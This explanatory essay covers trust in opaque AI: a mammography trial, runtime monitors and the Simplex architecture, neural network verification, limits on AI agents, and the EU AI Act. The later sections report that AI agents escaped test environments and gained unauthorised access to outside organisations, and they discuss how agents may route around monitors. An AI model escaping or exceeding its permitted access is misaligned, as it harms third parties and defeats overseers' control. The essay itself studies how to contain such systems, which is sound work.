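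In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the view a basis in reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain how. Most people trust thermometers on this basis. To judge whether an algorithm is reliable, the lender's engineers can check that the code does what they intended, compare its predictions with how real loans turned out, and test whether the scores stay stable when the inputs change slightly. They can also look at how similar networks performed at other lenders and ask credit experts to judge the results.

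Reliabilists have long had trouble deciding which process to measure. Suppose the network is right about 95 percent of all applicants but only 70 percent of those who recently moved from abroad. A woman who arrived last year belongs to both groups, and the lender has much less reason to trust her score than the overall figure suggests. Durán and Jongsma themselves do not think a reliable result is enough to act on. A doctor who rightly believes an algorithm's prediction still has to work out what would be good for the patient.

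### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for relying on tested performance comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this procedure or one supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers each procedure found.

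Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system flagged roughly the top 1 percent as extra high risk. For scores of 8 and above, it also marked suspicious places on the image, but the radiologists were supposed to keep the marks hidden until they had read the images. The radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests.

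| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44 percent fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some tumours would never have harmed anyone. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade growths inside the milk ducts, where overtreatment is a concern, did not increase.

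The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found a rate 12 percent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. They had set out to rule out an increase of 20 percent and narrowly did, but they could not rule out that the two procedures are equally good. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result with "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its heading. That is true of the women in the trial, who had about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with standard double reading, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

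The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers, and the extra detections account for roughly two-thirds of the rise. Researchers will need results from later screening rounds to determine how many of the women with these extra detections benefited.

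Even so, the trial strongly supports London's view. About 49,000 women went without a second reader because of a score that nobody could explain, and the trial found no sign that this harmed them. But it tested software and radiologists working together, so it cannot show how the software would perform alone. Radiologists were instructed to recall women in the extra-high group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of them. If the clinics had recalled everyone who scored 10, they would have called back 3,800 women instead of 1,110. The software failed for 342 women, and radiologists used the standard procedure for them.

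The way radiologists use the software may matter as much as the software itself. Two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, used AI differently and found only 4 to 5 percent more cancers. Hernström and colleagues think the difference might come from the software or from how they built it into the reading of images in the MASAI trial. They showed radiologists the risk scores to make them more alert with high-risk images and less ready to suspect cancer in low-risk ones. The trial cannot separate the effect of showing the scores from the effects of the marks and the second reader.

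Practice may also have mattered. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, the AI-supported procedure found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and the standard one 5.1, a gain of about 20 percent that was not statistically significant. By the end, the gain was 29 percent. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the system and came to trust it more as they saw what further tests found in the women they recalled. The two gains are close enough that the change could also be due to chance.

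### Handlers and dogs

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people work with opaque systems as handlers work with dogs, getting to know each system through use. He is mainly concerned with war, where soldiers have little time to study an explanation, but also with medicine. Nobody can see into a dog's mind, and a dog may disobey, but armies still take dogs into combat alongside people who have trained with them. An owner often trusts her dog more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood concludes that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. A handler must be able to predict which situations will make the dog go wrong, but does not need to know why it acts as it does.

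This would involve handlers in a system's development. They would be there during training, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break the system to find its limits. In the field they would decide when it was safe to let it act and be responsible for the result. Afterwards they would help technicians look for faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood thinks an army cannot simply buy a finished system and hand it to soldiers who have never worked with it, just as it could not do so with a dog. At the lender, loan officers would spend weeks with the engineers before the network scored a real applicant, testing it on invented applicants until they found the kinds it misjudged. That could satisfy the tracing condition, if the condition requires someone to understand what the system can do but not how it does it.

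Wood lists several ways the comparison with dogs fails. A dog's mistake is confined to that dog, but networked weapons can all repeat the same error. Dogs go wrong out of fear or frenzy, while AI systems go wrong because of programming errors, enemy jamming or poisoned training data, and a single mistake may indicate a fault throughout the system. It is also unclear how a machine could be sincere, as a dog can. Handlers may also grow too attached to their machines. One bomb disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot whose purpose was to keep soldiers out of danger.

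The strongest objection to the proposal is probably that animals and neural networks make errors for different reasons. A frightened dog usually looks frightened, and people have had thousands of years to learn the signs. A network trained on poisoned data can give a wrong answer in exactly the same form as a right one. Wood accepts that handlers would have to learn different cues, but sometimes there may be none. He also notes that owners who know their pets well are not always good at predicting their behavior, and that handlers need some technical knowledge.

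Familiarity also needs feedback to improve judgment. The Swedish radiologists learned within weeks or months whether a woman they had recalled had cancer. Loan officers do not learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, so ten years with the network might make them more confident about refusals but no better at judging them.

Feedback and tests only reveal problems in what they measure. Wood gives the example of a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of civilians nearby. If the army counted only hits, the system would have a perfect record even if it harmed civilians.

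### The duty to explain

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, objects to opaque AI even if it is reliable. He argues that doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy, and that they cannot provide it unless they can explain a diagnosis or treatment. A patient who hears why her doctor thinks she has cancer is less likely to deny it and refuse treatment. She can hardly make an informed choice among three therapies if all the doctor can say is that a computer ranked one first. Explanations also help patients put up with side effects. Chan cites evidence that patients are more likely to keep to a treatment if their doctor answers all their questions.

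He replies to the lithium example that the decision to prescribe the drug can be understood even though its mechanism is a mystery. The psychiatrist knows that her patient has unstable moods and how often lithium worked when researchers tried it on people like him. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, she does not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. This is a good reply. A Swedish radiologist could likewise tell a woman that a trial of 100,000 women supports using the software, but that would not explain why she was called back for more tests.

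Even without the comparison with lithium, however, London can hold that a doctor's first duty is to use whatever helps patients most. Chan cites an estimate that diagnostic errors contribute to about 10 percent of patient deaths in the United States, so refusing a more accurate system could do great harm. Chan allows exceptions for patients in such a bad state that they have little to lose, and for doctors who use AI as a "co-pilot" and can confirm its suggestion for themselves, as a writer can check a spellchecker's correction.

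The co-pilot exception covers the marks on the Swedish mammograms, because a radiologist can look at the marked place and decide whether it is a tumour. If she recalls the woman and a biopsy finds cancer, the doctor can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the software. The exception fits the triage less well, because nobody independently confirmed that a woman who scored 4 could do without a second reader. A strict version of Chan's rule would therefore forbid the triage, which saved most of the work, although the trial found no harm from it. The rule also excludes AI where it detects something doctors cannot, which Chan recognises as a large part of AI's appeal.

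Others take a middle position. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations, which Rudin rejects, can help clinicians justify decisions made with AI. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Fairness when care is scarce

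Giving a liver to one patient denies it to another, which is not true of a mammogram. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, argue that this difference changes what an algorithm must provide. They distinguish justice in outcomes, which concerns how much good the livers do, from justice in procedure, which concerns how the hospital decides. They agree with London that accuracy matters most for outcomes, but they think a fair procedure needs accountability, protection against bias and transparency, and that an algorithm nobody can explain threatens all three.

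One reply is that insisting on an explanation would lead to more deaths. Suppose doctors have 1,000 livers to give out, and 850 recipients would be alive after five years if the doctors followed an opaque model, compared with 840 if they followed a readable one. The ten additional people who would survive under the opaque model have a strong claim too. Rueda and colleagues point out that greater accuracy does not always mean less explainability, and some hospitals might be able to have both. Hospitals that cannot have both at least need to know whether the difference is ten lives or none, which is a reason to measure it as Rudin proposes.

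A lottery can be fair without giving the losers reasons, because everyone can check that it treated them alike. But a patient who is denied a liver transplant because of an opaque score cannot tell whether the score depended on her age, her postcode or a mistake in her records. Citing the model's average accuracy does not address her complaint, because she wants to know whether the hospital judged her by relevant facts.

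### Updates and changing patients

A fifty-year-old trial of lithium carbonate is still evidence about the tablets sold today because the compound hasn't changed, but a vendor can change an AI model overnight. The Swedish results come from version 1.7.0 of Transpara, used on images from one manufacturer's machines. Researchers enrolled the first women in April 2021 and published the interval cancer figures in January 2026, and a vendor is unlikely to leave its software unchanged for that long. Even if it did, the model would be used with new scanners and on different patients.

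Drugs have part of this problem too, because doctors often prescribe them to people unlike those in the trials. London's answer is to keep testing each model and limit it to validated uses. A clinic could test a new version on several years of stored mammograms from women whose later health it knows, and find out in days whether the new version reads them worse than the old one.

That check would leave out the radiologists. If the new version flagged twice as many images, they might start to dismiss its flags, and a test on stored images would not reveal this. In Wood's comparison, it would be like giving the handler a new dog. Medical device regulators have to decide how big a change requires new evidence, and they cannot ask for a trial of 100,000 women each time. Clinics will therefore often use a version with weaker evidence than the one in the trial.

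## The view that an opaque system can be kept within fixed limits

When a vendor updates an opaque model, tests of the old version become weaker evidence of how the model will behave. Engineers who build aircraft and robots often avoid this problem by assuming that the model might do anything and restricting what its commands can cause. Their main method is runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor replaces the model's command with a safe one when the system nears a limit.

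*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the opaque part was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times to tell the student to recover. During the third call, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up. It did this without any information about what was wrong with the pilot.

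### The monitor and the fallback

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual design, called the Simplex architecture, which has three components. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, proposes commands that are not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller can do little more than bring the machine out of danger. A monitor contains the rule for switching between the two. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to replace software while a system was running.

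Suppose a neural network flies a delivery drone that must not cross the boundary of an airfield. Many times a second, the network outputs a command, and a monitor calculates whether the drone could still stop before the boundary after carrying it out. If so, the command goes to the motors. If not, a safe controller takes over, brakes the drone as hard as it can and holds it in a hover.

The drone is flying towards the boundary at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, which is 400 ÷ 10, or 40 metres. If the switch takes half a second to act, the drone covers another 10 metres first, so the monitor must switch when the boundary is 50 metres away. This calculation doesn't depend on how the network reasons, so the answer would be the same if a person or a random number generator were flying the drone.

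The drone's position does enter the sum. If its satellite receiver can be wrong by 15 metres, a drone that seems to be 65 metres from the boundary may really be at 50, so the monitor has to switch at 65. In general, the drone may continue only while

distance > v²/(2b) + vt + e

where v is its speed, b its braking rate, t the delay and e the largest position error. At 10 m/s the limit falls to 30 metres, so a slower drone can fly much closer to the boundary.

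Hobbs and colleagues define two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that obeys the rule now, such as every drone position on the permitted side of the boundary. The *safe set* contains only the states from which the available controls can keep the system within the rule indefinitely. A drone 20 metres from the boundary at 20 m/s is in the constraint set but not in the safe set, because it needs at least 40 metres to stop. A monitor therefore has to act before the system leaves the safe set, because waiting until the rule is broken would be too late.

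Unlike the network, the safe controller does not have to deliver parcels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, and it is why engineers can check the safe controller thoroughly. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the check does not get harder when the network grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the network. The drone's maker could install a new network every week without changing the 65-metre rule.

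Some systems adjust the command instead of switching controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of one such system, a filter on a modified F-16, in September 2024. As the aircraft approached a limit, the filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It completed all 14 test points, including some where pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. The tests were few and people were flying, but the filter had to cope with a fast aircraft and a pilot working against it.

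### Operating domains

The drone's 50-metre rule depends on the brakes working as the engineers expected. If a strong tailwind reduces braking to 4 m/s², the drone travels 10 metres during the delay and another 50 while braking, so it stops 10 metres past the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model of the machine is invalid when the real machine differs significantly from that model.

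Engineers can plan for the worst case, but this takes up space. Over a field 200 metres wide, a 65-metre margin on each side leaves a 70-metre strip where a drone can fly towards either edge at full speed. Planning for a tailwind as well raises each margin to 75 metres and narrows the strip to 50 metres.

They also have to state the operating domain the calculation covers, such as winds below 10 m/s, parcels under 2 kg and a position error of at most 15 metres. Software can enforce some of these conditions, for example by preventing takeoff with a heavier parcel. If the wind rises during a flight, the drone has to land while its braking figures are still valid.

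The lender's network has an operating domain too, and part of it is just as easy to enforce. A few lines of code could send every application for more than €20,000 to a loan officer. The condition that applicants resemble those in the old records is harder to enforce. A 24-year-old who has paid off a mortgage may be within the usual ranges for age and debt, and so pass a separate check on each, yet be unlike any of the 400,000 past borrowers.

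A reliable monitor does not make a bad controller useful, because if the network keeps steering towards the boundary, the drone will keep stopping and deliver nothing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that most existing filters for vehicles deal with collisions, road limits and single manoeuvres, but do not check whether a command that is safe now will leave the vehicle unable to finish its journey. Hobbs and colleagues likewise intend runtime assurance to add to people's confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

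### Proving properties of the network itself

Another way to set a limit is formal verification, which means proving that the network will never give certain outputs. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because this raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers, they tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

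Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation always leaves untested inputs between the encounters it covers.

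In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten rules for these networks and tried to prove them for every input in a given range. One rule was that a network must never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead within certain ranges of distance and speed. Their program searched for an input that would break the rule, and the rule was proved if the program could show that no such input existed.

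A computer cannot try every input, since distances and angles vary continuously, but it can use the structure of the network. The 300 hidden units work like those in the lender's network. Each is either on and passes its total along, or off and passes on zero because its total is negative. Once the program has fixed which units are on, the rest of the network is ordinary linear arithmetic, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method (unrelated to the Simplex architecture) can determine whether any input breaks the rule. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to check one by one.

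Katz and colleagues found ways to skip most of the combinations of on and off units. Suppose a unit's total is 2x − 6. If x can be anything from 0 to 10, the unit may be on or off, so the program may have to examine both cases. If the rule concerns only values of x from 4 to 5, the total is between 2 and 4, so the unit is always on. Each unit settled this way halves the number of combinations. Fixing one unit also narrows the possible totals of later ones, and the researchers often found that trying both cases for about 10 percent of the units settled all the others.

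Six of the ten rules held on every network the researchers tested, including the rule about an aircraft directly ahead, which they proved for 42 networks. The program took about 110 hours to prove a rule about distant, slower aircraft on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on another rule, which it tried on only one network. Another search found an input for which a network contradicted the original table, and the researchers said that retraining would address this.

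The remaining rule failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers report that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they sometimes keep recommending a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The rule was therefore too strict. A proof can only show that a network obeys a rule, and people still have to decide whether the rule is right.

The verification program needs all of the network's weights, but nobody has to understand what any of them means, and the proof did not make the networks any easier to understand. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic to save time and acknowledged that this did not give a strict guarantee.

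The time needed for a proof grows quickly. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids very rapid growth in the worst case. Each additional unit can double the number of combinations, and a wider range of inputs leaves more units unsettled. For one test point, proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

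### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven in 2026. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, although some of these problems had originally taken days.

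Progress on larger networks has been slower. One set of 60 problems used image classifiers that researchers had trained to make proofs easier, and the best tool solved 38 of them. The organisers had chosen many of these problems because they were hard. But even on the full set of test pictures, where one such classifier labelled 84 percent correctly, a leading tool could prove for only 66 percent that slight changes in brightness would not change the label. The competition also included transformers, the type of network behind language models, but with only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. Ladner and colleagues write that verification "remains an open problem".

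A proof about an image classifier may also cover very little. ACAS Xu receives distances and angles, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is ahead" as a range of numbers, but nobody can write "a child is in the road" as a range of pixel values. The rules for image classifiers therefore mostly require that the label stay the same when the pixels of one particular picture change slightly, which leaves out nearly everything a camera might see.

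The tools sometimes make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required evidence, and another gave 58. When a tool claims that a network breaks a rule, it supplies an input that anyone can run through the network to check. A claim that the rule always holds is harder to check, and the organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that other programs can verify. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, was written largely by an AI coding assistant over two months, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Its users can rely on code written by an opaque system to the extent that they can check the results.

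It is still largely impractical to prove that a language model will stay within fixed limits. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a method which only observes a model's answers may have to try every possible text to prove that a rule always holds. GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the words and parts of words that it processes. That allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that proofs are practical only if the permitted inputs follow a strict pattern, such as a form with a few fixed options.

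Methods that use a model's internals can certify its output against small changes to the numbers that represent one text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2's next word would stay the same when those numbers changed by 0.002. The method certified 40 percent of its samples when it used a safety factor that left no wrong certificates in the tests. Rewording a sentence would probably change the numbers far more. Engineers who want firm limits on today's most capable models therefore have to put them outside the model.

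### When fixed limits work

Limits outside the model depend on four conditions. People must be able to define the hazard without relying on the model, and they must be able to measure how close it is. They also need a safe fallback and enough time to reach it. The drone meets all four conditions, but many uses of AI do not.

Fixed limits protect people only from dangers that someone has already identified. The pneumonia network is a difficult case because the danger is sending home a patient who will die there, and the network's purpose is to predict who will die. A hospital could add a rule that no asthmatic goes home on the network's advice, but it would first have to suspect a problem with asthma.

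A monitor that enforces a limit can itself be opaque, depending on what it has to measure. A satellite receiver and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to monitor an airfield boundary. But a monitor that keeps a car away from pedestrians has to recognise pedestrians, and if it uses a neural network to do so, it is opaque too. Engineers would then need evidence that this second network works, which is the problem they had hoped to avoid.

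The right fallback depends on the setting. A drone can usually hover safely, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. The lender can return to its points table or cap the amount it lends each day. The cap would limit its losses but would not help the woman at 11 percent, because wrongly refusing her a loan would not breach it.

Several systems together are harder to limit than one. If two drones fly towards each other at 20 m/s and each needs 50 metres to stop, they must switch to their backup controllers while they are at least 100 metres apart. A monitor that checks only its own drone's distance to a fixed boundary would react too late. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex in which each machine has its own monitor, and notes that safety then depends on how all of them interact.

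### Limits on software agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by using other software. It might update a customer database, send letters or make payments. Its state includes everything it can read or change, which is much harder to describe than a drone's position and speed.

Some limits still work well. Suppose the lender uses an agent to answer complaints and lets it refund up to €50 at a time, with at most 20 refunds a day. The payment system enforces both limits, so the agent cannot refund more than €1,000 a day, whatever its reasons. This is the same kind of calculation as the drone's stopping distance. If the agent has no password for the loan records, it should not be able to delete them.

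The agent could also falsely write to a customer that she has no right to appeal, and no permission setting can detect that the statement is false. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which concerns agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems, similarly distinguishes between the procedure for approving a change, which a gate can enforce with certainty, and judgements about whether the change makes sense, which remain probabilistic. *GURU* uses a rules engine to switch between learned agents and validated software. This works best where the rules concern quantities that ordinary software can calculate.

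An agent that has not yet acted can often fall back safely on doing nothing. But a payment may be gone within a second, so the lender has to check it beforehand. The lender can require a person's approval before irreversible acts and make other acts reversible, for instance by keeping deleted records for 30 days. If the agent asked for approval 300 times a day, the staff would soon approve every request without checking it.

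Singapore's government recommended limits of this kind in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement by the country's digital ministry, advises organisations to choose suitable tasks for agents and to restrict their autonomy and their access to tools and data. It also recommends that organisations require human approval at significant checkpoints, test agents, control their access to permitted services, and train the people who use them. The ministry warns of automation bias, in which people trust agents too much because they have been reliable in the past. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

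None of these measures requires anyone to follow the model's reasoning. An opinion piece in the Norwegian publication Digi.no praises the framework for involving people at critical and irreversible choices instead of having them watch continuously. It also describes "watchdog agents" that report unusual behaviour. These may be useful as an extra alarm, but one built on a language model is not the simple, checked monitor that runtime assurance requires.

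Agents also make it harder to ensure that every command passes through the monitor, which the whole approach assumes. The drone's network has no other route to the motors, but an agent that can write and run code may find a route that nobody knew about, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The effectiveness of a limit on such an agent therefore depends on how well the limit's designers know what the agent can reach.

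### Misconfigured tests

Other incidents in 2026 had a simpler cause. AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems by giving them practice targets, which are supposed to be cut off from real systems. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had reached the internet during such tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026). The company attributed the internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that worked on the tests.

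Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Irregular described it as the same problem with the test environment and said that the model did not have to break out of anything (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Google was the last to disclose. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular traced breaches at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to a single issue and had told the companies in late July. Irregular's chief executive said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the firm corrected this the same day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*).

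Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest of Anthropic's incidents to April. The company did not discover it until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its records. All three models had wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation. The companies could have prevented the incidents without understanding the models any better, by checking that the limit existed. Before each test, for example, a harmless program inside the environment could try to open an outside web page, and the test would begin only if the attempt failed. An alarm on outgoing traffic could catch a gap that opened later.

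A second barrier helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. If two barriers are each missing in one test out of 100, and the mistakes are independent, both will be missing in one test out of 10,000. If the same person sets up both from the same instructions, both could be missing in close to one in 100. *GURU* describes a similar concern in nuclear plants, where a software fault can affect every identical copy of a control system at once. Engineers there defend against this by using systems of different designs. An AI company and its outside tester could likewise block internet access by different means, so that one firm's mistake would not remove both barriers.

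## The view that transparency should rise with stakes and scope

Most general regulation of AI demands more transparency from systems whose wrong outputs could do more harm (the stakes) and whose outputs reach more kinds of task, setting and person (the scope). It does not choose between readable models, testing and fixed limits. Hamilton Mann makes the usual case for this approach in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He argues that few people need to know why a streaming service recommended a film, and that too much detail would only confuse them. He advises organisations to put explainability first where a wrong decision could do serious harm, as in medicine or law, even if the system performs somewhat worse.

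To turn this view into law, lawmakers have to sort AI systems into classes and decide what disclosures each class requires. The European Union's AI Act does both in detail.

### The classes in the EU AI Act

DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) lists the Act's four levels of risk as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans systems of unacceptable risk. For limited-risk systems, it mainly requires openness about what they are, so people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot. It imposes almost no duties for minimal-risk systems, which include spam filters and most other software.

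A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, as many medical devices do. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, which includes recruitment, border control and judging whether a person is creditworthy. The lender's network falls under Annex III. Aircraft and cars follow their own sector laws, as machinery now does.

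Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not its opacity. If the lender trained a readable model on the same 400,000 loans, that model would be high-risk too. The lender also can't avoid the classification by having a loan officer sign each decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft guidelines from the European Commission state that human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

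### What overseers must understand

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, who uses it. The lender trained its own network, so it is both.

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, any foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, the system's performance on particular groups of people. The instructions must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so the Act seems to allow systems that have none.

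Article 14 deals with the people who oversee the system. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* lists five things that a provider must enable them to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do well enough to monitor it and notice faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
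- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Only the first item is about understanding the system, and its wording is "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Article 14 does not mention the system's internal computation. The head of risk could meet this requirement by knowing that the network is accurate for salaried applicants and inaccurate for recent immigrants, without knowing why.

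The drafting history supports the same reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. Even then, the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) took the technical part of this to mean that engineers could accurately describe what the system can and cannot do. The final text is weaker, replacing "fully" with "properly" and adding "relevant". For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the safeguard Article 14 adds is more people. At least two must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

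The third item can also be read more strictly. To interpret a score of 11 percent correctly, a loan officer may need to know only that about 11 in 100 such applicants default, or she may need to know what produced this score. Article 14 mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", which suggests that overseers should use such tools where they exist, not that every system must have them.

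A better argument for the stricter reading starts from Article 14's general requirement that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". If loan officers could not recognise a wrong score without seeing its reasons, the lender might have to provide reasons even though the five items don't mention them. Experiments are needed to find out whether reasons would help. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how hard it is to define when oversight is effective. It also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules.

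### What the refused applicant can ask for

The woman whose loan the lender refused has a different claim, to an explanation of the decision. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

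The lender might write that its network put her risk at 11 percent and that it refuses anyone above 8 percent. That describes the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but it gives her nothing to dispute. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. This seems the better reading, because an explanation that gives her only the score and the limit isn't very "meaningful". The lender would then need to give reasons for her score, although its overseers could do their job under Article 14 without them. Article 86 doesn't settle whether an approximate post hoc explanation would be enough.

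The right under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. A hospital alert will usually be high-risk as a medical device, under Annex I, so patients would have no claim under Article 86 even if their lives depended on the alert. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc doubts that the article will have much practical effect, partly because EU data protection law contains an equivalent right.

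### Dates and guidance

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I.

Many systems will have longer to comply. If a private company puts a system into service before the relevant date, the Act applies only once the company significantly changes the system's design. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.) The lender therefore has a reason to keep its present network unchanged, although the network's predictions will get worse as borrowers change. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining the same network on newer loans counts as a significant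 change.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 isn't in any of them, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems doesn't apply yet, and older systems are exempt from all of the Act except its bans. A court might disagree, but read literally, these provisions would prevent the woman from using the right for decisions based on the lender's present network until the lender redesigns it, and perhaps until December 2027 even if it does so sooner.

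The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, contain practical examples of each class. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the draft isn't binding, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's guidelines are also to cover the requirements themselves, including those in Articles 13 and 14.

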